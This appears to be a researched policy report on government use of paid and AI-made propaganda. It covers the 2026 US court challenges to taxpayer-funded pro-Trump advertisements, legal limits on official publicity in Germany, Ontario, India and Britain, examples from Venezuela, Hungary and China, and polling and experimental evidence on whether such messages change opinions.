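Before autumn 2026, GAO was the main body applying the propaganda rider, and it could not make an agency take anything down. That autumn, the Trump administration bought national television time for advertisements that praised the president. A coalition that included the watchdog group Common Cause sued in New York, and the Democratic National Committee sued in Washington. In October, judges in both cities found that the government had probably broken the rider and ordered it to stop some of its messages. In November, after the midterm elections, both judges refused to issue longer-lasting orders.

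### What the advertisements showed

The first spot, which promises to defeat communism, socialism and Marxism, aired on 23 September, according to the commentator Amee Vanderpool (2026). It shows dozens of pictures of Trump in 30 seconds while a singer repeats "love me" and Dana White, the head of UFC, praises Trump's toughness. A second spot celebrates the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, and uses remarks by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Bob Bauer (2026), who was White House counsel under President Obama, describes both spots in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"*.

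In another spot, "Final Battle", Trump walks down a hallway as he warns of "globalists" and "warmongers" in a voiceover. The DNC said it was almost identical to an advertisement from his 2024 campaign. The only difference was that the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government" replaced the campaign's logo at the end, according to Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026).

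The spots ran on Fox News, CNN and ABC, and during football broadcasts. The New York plaintiffs counted 13,972 airings at an estimated cost of $12.6 million, according to the Free Speech Center's *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

The money for the advertisements came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, in which Congress had set it aside to commemorate work on border security, for example with memorials or awards, as Raw Story reported. Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, held the money. *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (Lynch, 2026) reports the coalition's allegation that Trump told Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, to find money for the advertisements within the government. Vought's office, which controls when agencies can use the money Congress gives them, approved a request to raise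 this fund from $500,000 to $20.5 million on the day the request arrived. A federal judge remarked that the shift had taken only hours, according to *How quickly Trump admin moved taxpayer money for midterm propaganda ads* (Hutzler, 2026). The sum was still much smaller than Homeland Security's earlier $220 million campaign.

The White House called the spots public service announcements and described them as "educational" and "clearly not political", according to Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Trump taxpayer-funded TV ads* (2026) notes that critics in both parties objected. "Final Battle" is the hardest spot to defend as nonpolitical, because Trump's campaign had already used nearly the same advertisement to win votes.

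### Whether the advertisements used AI

It is unclear whether any of the challenged items used generative AI. Reports on the two cases describe highlight reels of speeches, reused campaign footage and an address from the Oval Office, but do not describe any item as AI-made. However, an editor could have used AI for a few shots in a highlight reel without viewers noticing.

The rulings still matter for AI-made messages, because the rider restricts what the government may pay for and neither judge's reported reasoning depends on how the pictures were made. If staff had generated the hallway scene in "Final Battle" with AI, the message and the funding source would have been the same.

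### How the plaintiffs used the rider in court

Federal courts normally hear only people who can show a specific injury of their own, a requirement called standing, so a taxpayer could not have stopped the advertisements merely by objecting to the use of taxes. The DNC could claim an obvious injury because its candidates were competing against a campaign that the Treasury was paying for. Common Cause is nonpartisan and has no candidates, but Judge Jennifer Rochon in New York found that the plaintiffs who had asked her for a longer order had standing, according to Public Trust Tracker. Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington had to accept, at least provisionally, that the DNC could sue before she could grant it an order.

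The rider doesn't expressly give anyone the right to sue, so the plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. That law lets people harmed by a federal agency's final decision ask a court to set aside the decision if it is unlawful. Since the rider is a law, a court can set aside a decision to spend money on propaganda that the rider bans.

The plaintiffs still needed a decision to challenge, and the budget office had made one when it released the $20 million, a step known as apportionment. On 28 October, AliKhan suspended the apportionment for the challenged advertisements. She found a "substantial likelihood" that the DNC would win its claim about the propaganda ban against the budget office and Homeland Security, Law360 reported. Protect Democracy had argued that the rider also covered money from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and AliKhan's provisional finding supports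 that view.

The Administrative Procedure Act is less useful against the White House, which posted many of the AI images that critics have objected to. The act applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not one. Courts have generally treated the president's closest aides the same way. AliKhan's October order did not decide the DNC's claim against the White House Office, where those aides work.

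The New York coalition had also sued the Executive Office of the President and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and had added constitutional claims. Rochon later ordered the removal of at least one video from the White House's YouTube channel. Courts therefore have some power over White House staff, but a White House meme would be harder to challenge than an agency's advertising contract.

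### The orders before the election

Both judges first issued temporary restraining orders, which are short emergency orders that last until a judge can consider a longer one, called a preliminary injunction.

| Date in 2026 | Judge | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Rochon | Ordered the government to cancel the remaining television advertisements |
| 14 October | Rochon | Extended that order to 8 November |
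| 22 October | Rochon | Extended it again, to 20 November |
| 28 October | AliKhan | Suspended the $20 million and blocked five advertisements, through 25 November |
| 30 October | Rochon | Ordered the removal of three online videos but left others up |
| 20 November | Rochon | Refused a preliminary injunction |
| 25 November | AliKhan | Refused a preliminary injunction |

Reports give different end dates for Rochon's first order because she extended it twice, the second time with both sides' agreement.

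On 5 October, Trump promised to pay for the advertisements himself, but the government-funded ones ran for another week. The coalition sued on 7 October and obtained its first court order on the night of Sunday, 11 October. By then, CBS News reported, the administration was saying that the campaign was about to end anyway.

Some of the advertisements ran in breach of the order. Two aired hundreds of times after the deadline, according to advertising data that CNN examined. The Justice Department apologised and told the court that Homeland Security had learned of the order late and was now complying. Rochon held a hearing on 14 October about whether the government had violated her order, but she is not known to have punished anyone.

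The first court order came 18 days after the first spot aired, much faster than GAO acts. But by the plaintiffs' estimate, the government had already spent nearly two-thirds of the money. A court order can stop the remaining spending, but it can't undo any effect of the ads on people who have already seen them.

In Washington, government lawyers told AliKhan on 15 October that the advertisements had stopped airing. The DNC replied that people could still watch them on the White House website and official social media accounts. On 28 October, AliKhan ordered the budget office and Homeland Security to stop developing, airing and distributing the five advertisements.

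### Where Rochon drew the line

By late October, the dispute in New York had moved from television to online videos. The coalition asked Rochon to have at least 13 items removed, and on 30 October she ordered the government to take down three. According to Mollman (2026), in *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms*, she called them "purely partisan", the phrase GAO uses for one kind of forbidden message.

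The clearest case was "$5,000 to Americans", a 33-second address from the Oval Office. In it, Trump tells viewers that a Democratic victory will bring an economic depression and that they will each have $5,000 if the Republicans win. Rochon said the video "directly asked" voters to support one party over another, and that she could hardly see any other way to read it.

The second video, "Every Democrat Voted Against No Tax on Tips", attacked Democrats for voting against part of Trump's programme and showed pictures of them, including some who were running for re-election. The third, "The Cost of Socialism", criticised candidates associated with the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing organisation. Rochon found that it contained "a call to action" because it urged voters to avoid candidates who shared the group's agenda.

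The government's lawyer, Jeffrey Oestericher, argued that the administration was lawfully communicating the president's policies and functions. Rochon accepted this argument for many of the other videos. According to Neumeister and Swenson, she noted that GAO allows the president's office to explain its policies, justify them and answer attacks on them. She called the restrictions the plaintiffs wanted "broad and far reaching" and thought the government would eventually win on many of the items.

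The White House said a "Biden-appointed activist judge" had issued a "lawless order". President Biden did nominate Rochon, but she had once clerked for Trump's sister, a federal appeals court judge. The complaint of bias is also hard to reconcile with the number of videos she left alone.

Rochon's distinction leaves officials a lot of freedom. A video can defend a tax cut, even a few days before an election, so long as it does not tell people how to vote. A communications office could easily follow her ruling by removing the Democrats' faces from the video about tips and keeping the praise for the president.

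That would not always make a message lawful. The White House had defended its first television spot partly by arguing that it contained no call to action, but Rochon still blocked the television campaign. In November, AliKhan said the Washington case "would be in a different posture" if an advertisement had attacked a specific candidate. This implies that none of the five she blocked had done so, yet she thought the spending on them was probably unlawful. A message can therefore probably break the rider without asking for a vote or naming an opponent. The television spots were also harder to defend than a video that staff posted online, because they used money that Congress had provided for border security commemorations.

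Rochon's 30 October order was also narrow. It named three videos, so it would do little about a fourth with a new script and the same message. Replacing a television advertisement used to take time and money, but an office with generative AI could make another video the same day. AliKhan's suspension of the funds is harder to evade this way because it applies to the source of the money. It would be less effective against AI-made posts, which need no advertising budget.

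### After the election

A judge will normally grant a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo. Judges also consider the effect on the other side and on the public. Before an election, irreparable harm is fairly easy to show, because nobody can hold the vote again if unlawful advertising changes the result. After voting ends, an order against the same advertisements cannot protect that election.

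On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Justice Department told Rochon that the coalition's request was moot, meaning she no longer had a live dispute to decide. She disagreed, finding that the case fell under an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition but evading review". Election cases often qualify because a campaign of a few weeks can end years before the lawsuit does.

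The exception let the lawsuit continue, but Rochon refused the injunction on 20 November because the plaintiffs had not made the required "strong showing of imminent and irreparable harm". She wrote that the urgency of their earlier requests had come from elections that "have now passed", according to WDBO's *Judge declines long-term ban on Trump's taxpayer-funded ads* (2026).

Five days later, AliKhan reached the same result in a 25-page opinion. The DNC had argued that the advertisements could still hurt it in a December run-off for a House seat in Louisiana, and that the 2028 presidential race had already begun (Dixon, 2026, *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded Pro-Trump Ads*). It also argued that campaigning was now "permanent". AliKhan answered that this argument would let the DNC seek emergency orders "in perpetuity", because there is always an election somewhere in the country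 (Swenson and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*).

Her reply is persuasive about emergency orders, which would mean little if any distant election could justify one. The government had also stopped using public money to air the advertisements, so there was no broadcast to stop. But both rulings leave plaintiffs very little time. They cannot easily get an order before an advertising campaign starts, because they may not know about it, and they are unlikely to get one after the vote. An administration that begins advertising a few weeks before an election can do much of what it wants until the vote. AI-made posts could leave plaintiffs even less time, since a video posted the night before a vote could reach most of its audience before a judge had read the complaint.

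Reports conflict on whether AliKhan also changed her mind about the law. ABC News' *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the DNC had not shown that it was likely to win, as does Public Trust Tracker. But Raw Story quotes a footnote in which she wrote that nothing in her opinion should "cast doubt on the DNC's likelihood of success on the merits". She repeated her earlier finding that the claim against the budget office and Homeland Security "is likely to succeed". Her refusal to issue the ban is best read as a ruling about harm, because her own words are better evidence than summaries of them.

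### Questions the courts have not settled

Neither judge has issued a final ruling on whether the advertisements violated the rider. Their October findings were predictions about who would win, made quickly and without a trial, and other courts do not have to follow them.

The most important open question for AI-made posts may be whether staff time counts as spending. The Justice Department argued that the White House employees who made the videos had received their regular salaries, so there was "no diversion of appropriated funds". AliKhan said she was "doubtful" of this argument but did not have to resolve it. If other courts accepted it, most official AI posts would fall outside the rider, because their only cost may be an officer's working hours and a software subscription. GAO counts staff time as spending, however small the amount. Even if courts agreed with GAO, a plaintiff would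 have to show that a particular post had caused an injury.

The courts must also decide how the law treats videos that public employees make and private donors pay to air. In filings on 19 and 20 October, the DNC alleged that MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, was airing two videos that the White House had put on YouTube. One was the attack on Democrats over the tax on tips, and the other was about Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide. The DNC said White House staff had made the first video unlawfully.

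Rochon's order of 30 October barred the government from distributing the three videos through authorised third parties, including MAGA Inc. Government lawyers asked her that night to exclude the super PAC because it was not a party to the case and the government did not control it. She is not known to have ruled on the request. The lawyers' argument had some merit, since works by federal employees generally have no copyright in the United States and a super PAC may not need permission to show them. But if private funding of the airtime were enough to make such videos lawful, an administration could have public staff produce advertisements for its supporters for free.

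Both lawsuits continue. AliKhan gave the parties until 9 December to propose next steps. Bradley Girard, a lawyer for the New York coalition, said it would pursue the case "to prevent this from happening in the future". No appeal is known in either case. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked GAO and the Office of Special Counsel to investigate the advertisements, and sought a full account of what they cost and who paid for them. GAO is not known to have answered.

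In September, before either lawsuit was filed, Bauer predicted that any consequences would probably depend on Congress. He underestimated the courts, which stopped some of the advertisements before the election. But no judge is known to have ordered anyone to repay the money, and Congress could still demand the records, hold hearings or write clearer limits into the next spending law.

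## Practice and legal limits in other countries

Governments outside the United States have also shown their own publics AI-made material, but it is often harder to tell whether the state was responsible. In Hungary, much of the best-known material came from the ruling party, and in Venezuela, state television broadcast clips whose maker is still uncertain. Some countries limit government publicity in ways the American rider doesn't. Germany restricts it before elections, and in Ontario, Canada, an auditor checks government advertisements before they run.

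### Venezuela's artificial newsreaders

In early 2023, Venezuelan state channel VTV showed a video in which House of News, which looked like an English-language news outlet, boasted about how much money a domestic baseball competition had made. No official figures existed. A VTV presenter told viewers that people were discussing the numbers "in the United States and a large part of Latin America", according to The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023).

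The evidence that the video was AI-made is strong. The outlet's two newsreaders, Noah and Daren, were stock avatars from Synthesia, a London company whose software turns a typed script into a video of someone reading it. In another clip, an avatar whose lips didn't quite match its words asked whether the media had exaggerated Venezuela's poverty. State television showed such videos as if they came from real American news channels, according to Semafor's *Venezuela uses AI avatars to disseminate propaganda*.

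The avatars spoke English with an American accent, and the videos had Spanish subtitles. Since the audience was Venezuelan, the accent was probably meant to make praise for the economy seem to come from abroad. American agencies used a similar trick in the Medicare news stories of 2004, though with a real person as the newsreader.

The state's responsibility for broadcasting the videos is much better established than its responsibility for producing them. President Nicolás Maduro rejected the suggestion that his government was behind them, joking that they were the work of "popular intelligence". The security firm Nisos, in *AI-Generated Venezuelan Disinformation Network*, found similarities between House of News and the work of an independent creative director in Venezuela, but that doesn't show whether he had a client. Someone also paid to run the videos as advertisements on TikTok, according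 to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Irish Times reported in *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) that YouTube suspended five accounts in March, including House of News.

### Hungary's ruling party and its government

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 until his party, Fidesz, lost the April 2026 election. In *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, called generative AI the most striking new feature of the campaign and found it throughout the messages of Fidesz and its allies. The table lists who posted four of the AI-generated videos and, separately, the government's known role.

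| Date | Who posted it | AI-made content | Known government role |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | An administrator of a Facebook group that Orbán founded | Ukrainian soldiers drag a man from his family and beat him to death | The Government Information Centre welcomed it |
| October 2025 | Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director | A conversation that never took place | His office answered questions about it |
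| Early 2026 | The Budapest branch of Fidesz | A soldier's execution while his daughter waits at home | None known |
| Before the 2026 election | Viktor Orbán | The president of the European Commission gives orders to the opposition leader, Péter Magyar | The prime minister posted it, as part of his party's campaign |

The execution video was the most memorable, but it came from the party, not the government. EDMO, which dates the video to January, and the OECD's incident record of 19 February, *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Outrage in Hungary* (2026), both attribute it to Fidesz.

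The government came closer to adopting the first video. Its information centre told the news site Telex, "We are glad that this video was made" (*Fidesz and AI*, 2025). The centre described József Sebestyén as a Hungarian killed in Ukraine during forced conscription, and said Hungary owed it to him to commemorate him. But a realistic video of a beating is a poor memorial, because viewers may mistake it for real footage of how he died.

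Balázs Orbán's office said it had disclosed that his video wasn't real, and sent Telex a screenshot as proof. In *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025), Telex judged the disclosure only partly successful. Facebook had also labelled the sound "original", which meant only that it wasn't taken from another video, but a viewer could easily have thought it was a recording of a real conversation. The prime minister's video of Magyar was more candid, as it openly used AI, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*.

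Official and ruling-party messages also reinforced each other. The government ran a national consultation, a public survey, which falsely claimed that Magyar's party, Tisza, was planning certain taxes and asked people whether they wanted them. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) reports that AI-made campaign material promoted the same fear. The survey isn't known to be AI-made, but it made the ruling party's claim look official.

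Krekó, Demény and colleagues describe Fidesz's AI campaign as part of the government's "cognitive warfare against its citizens" in *Hungary's 2026 election*. This description fits how closely the party and the state worked together, but it is less useful for deciding who broke which rule. A limit on public spending or official accounts may not cover a video that a party branch paid for and posted itself.

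### Chinese state media

In spring 2026, Chinese state media released a five-minute AI-generated animation in the style of classic martial arts films. It retold the war in Iran as an allegory, with the United States as a white eagle in royal dress, according to The Star's *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026). In February, the official news agency Xinhua released an AI-generated music video about the American threat to take over Greenland, in which a bald eagle in military uniform sang, "Anything I want, I'll get it." A Xinhua clip in March showed an eagle caging small birds in the name of security, though Newsday does not describe it as AI-made.

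These are clearly state messages, but their main audience is uncertain. State media post on X and Facebook, which China blocks, so at least some of these messages are meant for foreigners. The martial arts animation went viral, and the Associated Press photographed it playing on a phone in Beijing. Some people in China probably saw it, but that doesn't make it a domestic campaign. Its effect in China would also be hard to compare with that of an American meme, because Chinese censors can remove rival cartoons.

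### German and British officials

The known German examples are milder. In June 2026 Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, admitted that newspapers had published guest articles under his name without disclosing that AI had written them, according to ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben* (2026). He was the second leading Christian Democrat to face questions about heavy use of AI, after Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia. That August, federal ministries said in a survey, reported in *Ministerien nutzen KI nach eigenen Angaben nur als Unterstützung* (2026), that they used AI only to assist with speeches, articles and other texts, a claim readers cannot check from a finished article.

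In the same month, Julia Klöckner, the president of the German parliament, posted an AI-generated picture wishing pupils a good start to the school year, and several things about it provoked anger, according to ntv's *Klöckner zieht mit Instagram-Post Ärger auf sich* (2026). The reaction suggests that officials can be criticized for using AI even to send good wishes, though Klöckner represents parliament rather than the government, and a school greeting is hardly a persuasion campaign.

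British officials use generative AI in their daily work. Government Communications, the profession for civil servants who run press offices and campaigns, built its own drafting tool, Assist. Staff got a prototype in November 2023 and the live version in April 2025, according to *Accelerating content creation for government communicators*. The tool offers more than 50 ready-made prompts, and staff must take a training course before using it. It has spread to more than 175 government organisations, according to *Introducing Assist*.

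Assist helps with brainstorming, first drafts and reviews, so there is evidence that the office uses AI, but not that it used AI for any particular message. Any British government press release may now have started as an AI draft, and outsiders could not tell. This may matter little if a civil servant has checked the release properly.

### Germany's limits before elections

During the 1976 election campaign, the German government's press office and several ministries distributed millions of leaflets and brochures. They also bought magazine and newspaper advertisements that listed the government's achievements. The opposition Christian Democrats sued, and in March 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this publicity had violated the constitution's guarantees of democracy, equality among parties, and free and equal elections.

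The German court reasoned that the will of the people must flow from voters to the state, not the reverse, as Kliegel explains in *Freedom of Speech for Public Officials* (2017). Mark Yudof had a similar concern but doubted that judges could do much about it, whereas the court gave them tests to apply.

The German parliament's research service describes those tests in *Rechtmäßigkeitsanforderungen an die Öffentlichkeitsarbeit der Bundesregierung* (2014). The government may explain its decisions and plans, which the court considered necessary because citizens cannot judge policies they know nothing about. The government must keep to its own responsibilities and must not promote a party, openly or covertly, or use publicity to express a wish to stay in office. One sign that publicity has become campaigning is that advertising style clearly outweighs information.

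As an election approaches, the government must show "utmost restraint". It may not spend public money on reports of its work or successes, though it can still publish neutral information when something urgent happens. The court used the federal president's order setting the election date as a guide to when the period of restraint begins. For the September 2013 election, that order came in February, but the recognised pre-election period began on 22 April, five months before the vote.

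Outside that period, ministries have more freedom. In 2014 the labour ministry spent €1.15 million on a campaign for a pension reform that had not yet become law. The research service concluded that advertising a bill was not unlawful merely because the bill had not passed. In *Right to information*, the government cites the 1977 ruling as recognition that its publicity work is important.

Later rulings made it harder for ministers to attack opponents. On 4 November 2015 the education minister, Johanna Wanka, said on her ministry's website that the right-wing party AfD deserved a "red card" over a planned rally. Three days later the court granted the AfD an injunction. In its *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), the court confirmed that state neutrality also applies outside election campaigns. The government may answer criticism of its policies factually,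 but it has no "right to strike back" in kind.

Under these rules, even years before an election, a German ministry could hardly post an AI picture of an opposition politician crying, as the White House did with Elizabeth Warren. Ministers can still campaign as party politicians if they don't use the resources of their office. The federal president, whose role is mostly ceremonial, has more freedom. In 2014 the court rejected a complaint about President Joachim Gauck, who had called far-right protesters "nutcases".

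### Ontario's review before publication

Ministries in Ontario must submit most paid advertisements to the province's auditor general before running them, and they can't run one that the auditor finds unlawful. From January 2006 to June 2015, the auditor could use their own judgement to reject an advertisement if a primary objective was to promote the governing party's interests, or to give people a good impression of that party or a bad one of its critics.

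In 2015 the provincial government replaced that judgement with a checklist. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Review of Government Advertising* (2025), an advertisement now counts as partisan only if it contains one of these:

- the name, voice or image of a member of the provincial legislature or cabinet, unless the main audience is outside Ontario
- the name or logo of a recognised party
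- direct criticism of a named party or member
- a significant amount of the governing party's colour

The auditor must approve any advertisement that avoids all four and says the government paid for it. She can ask for evidence behind its claims but cannot reject it for being inaccurate. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario later recalled warning in 2015 that the change would permit "self-congratulatory" advertising at public expense.

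The auditor still records which advertisements she thinks would have failed the original test. In the year to March 2025, she recorded nine such campaigns, which cost C$43 million, or 38 per cent of all government advertising spending. One used the line "We're upgrading Ottawa's major routes" to promote highway projects that the government had proposed but not started. The following year, total spending reached a record C$114.8 million, and three of the ten most expensive campaigns would have failed the test, according to the auditor's *Review of Government Advertising* (2026).

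The advantage of a checklist is that ministries know what the auditor will accept before they spend any money, but the checklist also shows them how to get a partisan advertisement approved. One of the three campaigns, "Protect Ontario", included an animated Super Bowl commercial about building homes, highways and pipelines. The commercial isn't known to be AI-made, and Global News reported that an Ontario-based animator produced it.

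The review also leaves out the places where official AI images usually appear. Since 2015 a regulation has exempted advertisements on social media, even though the auditor reviews banner advertisements on ordinary web pages. In the year to March 2026, the province spent $9.1 million on social media and search advertising that the auditor could not review. Unpaid posts on a ministry's own account don't count as advertising for the purposes of the review. The auditor has asked the government to restore the original law and drop the exemption, but it has done neither.

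### India's rules on public advertising

In *Common Cause v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court approved guidelines that require government advertisements to be objective and related to official responsibilities, and forbid them to promote the ruling party. The court also limited photographs in the advertisements to the president, the prime minister and the chief justice. The next year it allowed photographs of state governors, chief ministers and other ministers as well. Common Cause, the Indian group that brought the case, is unrelated to the American watchdog of the same name.

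The court told the central government to appoint a three-member body to oversee the guidelines. That body can examine advertisements that have already run, but acting on its findings can take years. In January 2023, Delhi's publicity department demanded about 1.6 billion rupees from the party then governing the city, more than six years after the body had found that some of its advertisements broke the guidelines.

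A rule about photographs may be too narrow for synthetic media, because an official could argue that a cartoon or a cloned voice isn't a photograph. Ontario's checklist is clearer because it covers a politician's voice and image, however they were made. Neither rule would stop a government from using an AI-generated crowd of cheering citizens that doesn't include a politician.

### British rules on generative AI

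Britain's civil service code requires officials to be politically impartial, whatever tools they use. Government Communications also has a policy on generative AI, last updated on 1 August 2025. Its staff promise not to create misleading content or alter existing material in a way that changes its meaning. They must get a person's written consent before replicating that person's likeness, and must tell the public that the likeness has been replicated. A human has to review fixed material, such as posters, before it goes out. The same rules cover contractors.

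The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have broken the policy's ban on misleading changes. New York City's calls in Eric Adams's cloned voice would have met the policy's consent requirement but not the one on disclosure.

The policy is much weaker on disclosing other uses of AI. Communicators promise to consider these uses carefully and to declare them when doing so "supports the key messages of a campaign". An office would therefore have the least reason to disclose AI when viewers would most want to know about it, such as when it is used to create an emotional scene that never happened. The ban on misleading content may cover such a scene, but requiring disclosure of any realistic synthetic picture would be safer.

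The policy is also a set of internal standards, so it relies on communicators and their managers to follow it. It would have little effect on a minister's party account, where civil servants have no role.

### One AI video under three designs

Suppose a health ministry wants to advertise a hospital whose construction has not started. It uses AI to make a realistic television advertisement showing patients in bright new wards, with the words "We're building the care your town deserves." No politician or party appears. The ministry wants to run it a year before an election and again two weeks before the vote.

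| Design | A year before the vote | Two weeks before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's original review | The auditor probably rejects it | The auditor probably rejects it |
| Ontario's present review | The auditor must approve it | The ministry must withdraw it, because it isn't urgent |
| Germany's pre-election limits | It may be lawful if it informs people about the plan | It is probably unlawful |
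| Audit afterwards, as in India | It runs, and criticism may follow | It runs, and any finding comes after the vote |

Of these designs, only review before publication can keep the whole public from seeing the video. Ontario's auditor said the highways campaign, which also promoted unbuilt projects, would have failed her original test. But review works best when a ministry makes a few expensive advertisements. With generative AI, a ministry could submit a separate version for every town in the province, and it may treat a version as approved if the auditor doesn't answer within five business days. A reviewer could approve one script and set of pictures for all the versions, but would then be more likely to miss a change in one of them.

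Rules against government publicity before elections apply whether or not a picture is real. Two weeks before the vote, a German ministry could not advertise its success with footage of a finished hospital, whether genuine or AI-made. That is a great advantage when experts and detection software disagree about how an image was made, but it also means the rules place no extra restrictions on fakes. The White House posted Levy Armstrong's altered picture more than nine months before the midterms, so a pre-election rule alone would probably not have covered it.

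A silent period also needs someone to enforce it quickly. The Christian Democrats won their case in 1977, five months after the election. But the same court can act within days, as it did with the injunction against Wanka. In Ontario, the government itself stopped several advertisements during the February 2025 election, and officials sought an exemption for a commercial that could run in the United States, according to Global News.

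Auditing afterwards is the weakest way to protect a particular election. But an auditor can ask for records that viewers never see, such as the prompts staff typed, the versions they rejected and the invoices. Those records could show whether the ministry meant viewers to believe the hospital already existed. The auditor can get them only if the ministry has kept them, so requiring agencies to save their prompts and drafts would make audits much more useful.

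British government communicators could make the hospital video too, because their policy allows them to visualise government projects. They would have to avoid misleading people, and a caption saying that the building is only planned would probably be enough. But the caption would not make the video less partisan or more acceptable just before an election.

Neither the German Constitutional Court nor Ontario's auditor is known to have applied these limits to an AI-made government message. The auditor's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published in May 2026, examined how the public service approves and monitors AI systems, not its advertisements. In February 2024, a Berlin court granted the German government an injunction against fake AI-generated videos in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz seemed to discuss banning the AfD, as Engleitner reports in *Berlin District Court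 grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video* (2024).

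## Whether the messages change minds

How much official persuasion harms public consent depends partly on whether it works. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how a government's AI-made images or memes affect its own citizens' opinions. The closest evidence comes from polls about Trump's posts, experiments with AI-written articles and chatbots, and older research on state propaganda. This evidence suggests that AI can change minds when people give it several minutes of attention, but that a post people scroll past probably changes few. Governments may still have other reasons to publish such posts.

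### What a government may want from a post

| Effect sought | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | An opponent of deportations comes to support them | Answers before and after, compared with those of people who did not see the post |
| Energised supporters | A supporter who meant to stay at home votes | Turnout, donations or volunteering |
| Frightened opponents | A critic stays away from a protest | Attendance, or willingness to speak out |
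| Recruitment | A viewer applies to join ICE | Completed applications traced to the post |
| Attention | News programmes discuss the post | Views, shares and press coverage |
| A show of power | A critic decides that resistance is hopeless | Beliefs about the government's strength |

These aims can conflict. Michigan Public reported that a Border Patrol video from summer 2025, which is not known to be AI-made, told immigrants with criminal records that "Darkness is no longer your ally". That line could frighten an immigrant, delight a supporter and put off an undecided voter. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, told Boak that Trump's memes can energise his base, but that the voters likely to decide the midterms "are not going to be won over with memes."

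ICE's media team ranked its videos by how many people saw and responded to them, which measures attention but not whether the videos changed viewers' minds. In October 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,091 American adults about the AI video in which Trump drops excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. Half of Democrats had seen it, compared with 30 per cent of Republicans, so many of its viewers were unlikely to enjoy it.

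Share counts are also weak evidence that a message changed minds, because people sometimes share posts to condemn them. Supporters who share a post may have been just as enthusiastic before they saw it. Fear could even lower the count, since frightened critics may stop posting.

There is also direct evidence that popular styles can harm a politician's image. In *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, Sui (2026) analysed 16,572 Instagram videos from the accounts of 200 state legislative candidates and found that videos with informal visuals got more engagement. She also ran two experiments with AI-generated videos, which kept the candidate's face, voice and message the same but varied how informal the video looked and how personally the candidate spoke to viewers. Neither kind of informality made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.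 The study covered candidates rather than government agencies, and voters may judge an established president differently from a candidate they are seeing for the first time.

### Polls on Trump's AI posts

YouGov also showed people the fighter jet video and two others from Trump's personal account. One showed the arrest and imprisonment of Barack Obama, and the other an imaginary Gaza with a Trump hotel and a golden statue of Trump. Between 66 and 70 per cent of Americans disapproved of his posting each of the three videos. Republicans split almost evenly on the jet video, with 42 per cent approving and 43 per cent disapproving, and they chose "funny" more often than any other word to describe it.

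The picture that made Trump resemble Jesus did worse. In an April 2026 Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos poll of 2,560 adults, 87 per cent reacted negatively, including 80 per cent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). About nine in ten white evangelical Protestants disliked the picture, yet roughly seven in ten still approved of his work as president. People can evidently dislike a post without changing their view of the man who posted it, and the same is presumably true of posts they enjoy.

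Trump's overall approval ratings show no sign that the memes have won people over. Boak reports a July 2026 poll in which 33 per cent of adults approved of his performance. The share who strongly approved was 15 per cent, down from 22 per cent shortly after he took office. But petrol prices and the war with Iran affected those ratings, and nobody knows what they would have been without the memes.

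Official posts also reach an already suspicious audience. Fortune (2026) reported in September that few Americans trust political messages, even from their own party. AI-made material may add to the suspicion. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults in two rounds during and after the 2024 election. Those who thought they had seen more synthetic campaign material had less confidence in the election. The material may have lowered their confidence, or people who already distrusted elections may have been quicker to suspect that something was fake.

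### Early experiments with AI-written propaganda

Polls can't separate a message's effect from everything else that influences opinion. An experiment can, by choosing at random who sees the message.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 test of articles by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on 8,221 American adults. The researchers started with six articles from covert campaigns with likely links to Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 the article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style, and had it write new versions. Participants first said whether they agreed with the main points of four articles they had not read. They then read articles on the other two subjects and answered the same question about those.

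Among people who had not read an article, 24.4 per cent agreed with its main point. Agreement was 43.5 per cent among people who read a version written by GPT-3 and 47.4 per cent among those who read the original human-written propaganda. When the researchers improved the instructions to GPT-3 and used only the best of its three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the original.

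These are large effects, but the conditions favoured the propagandists. People answered straight after reading, and many of the claims were about things they had probably never considered, such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, whereas most Americans already have an opinion on deportation. They also did not know that a foreign state was probably behind the original articles, but anyone who sees a post on the White House account knows who published it.

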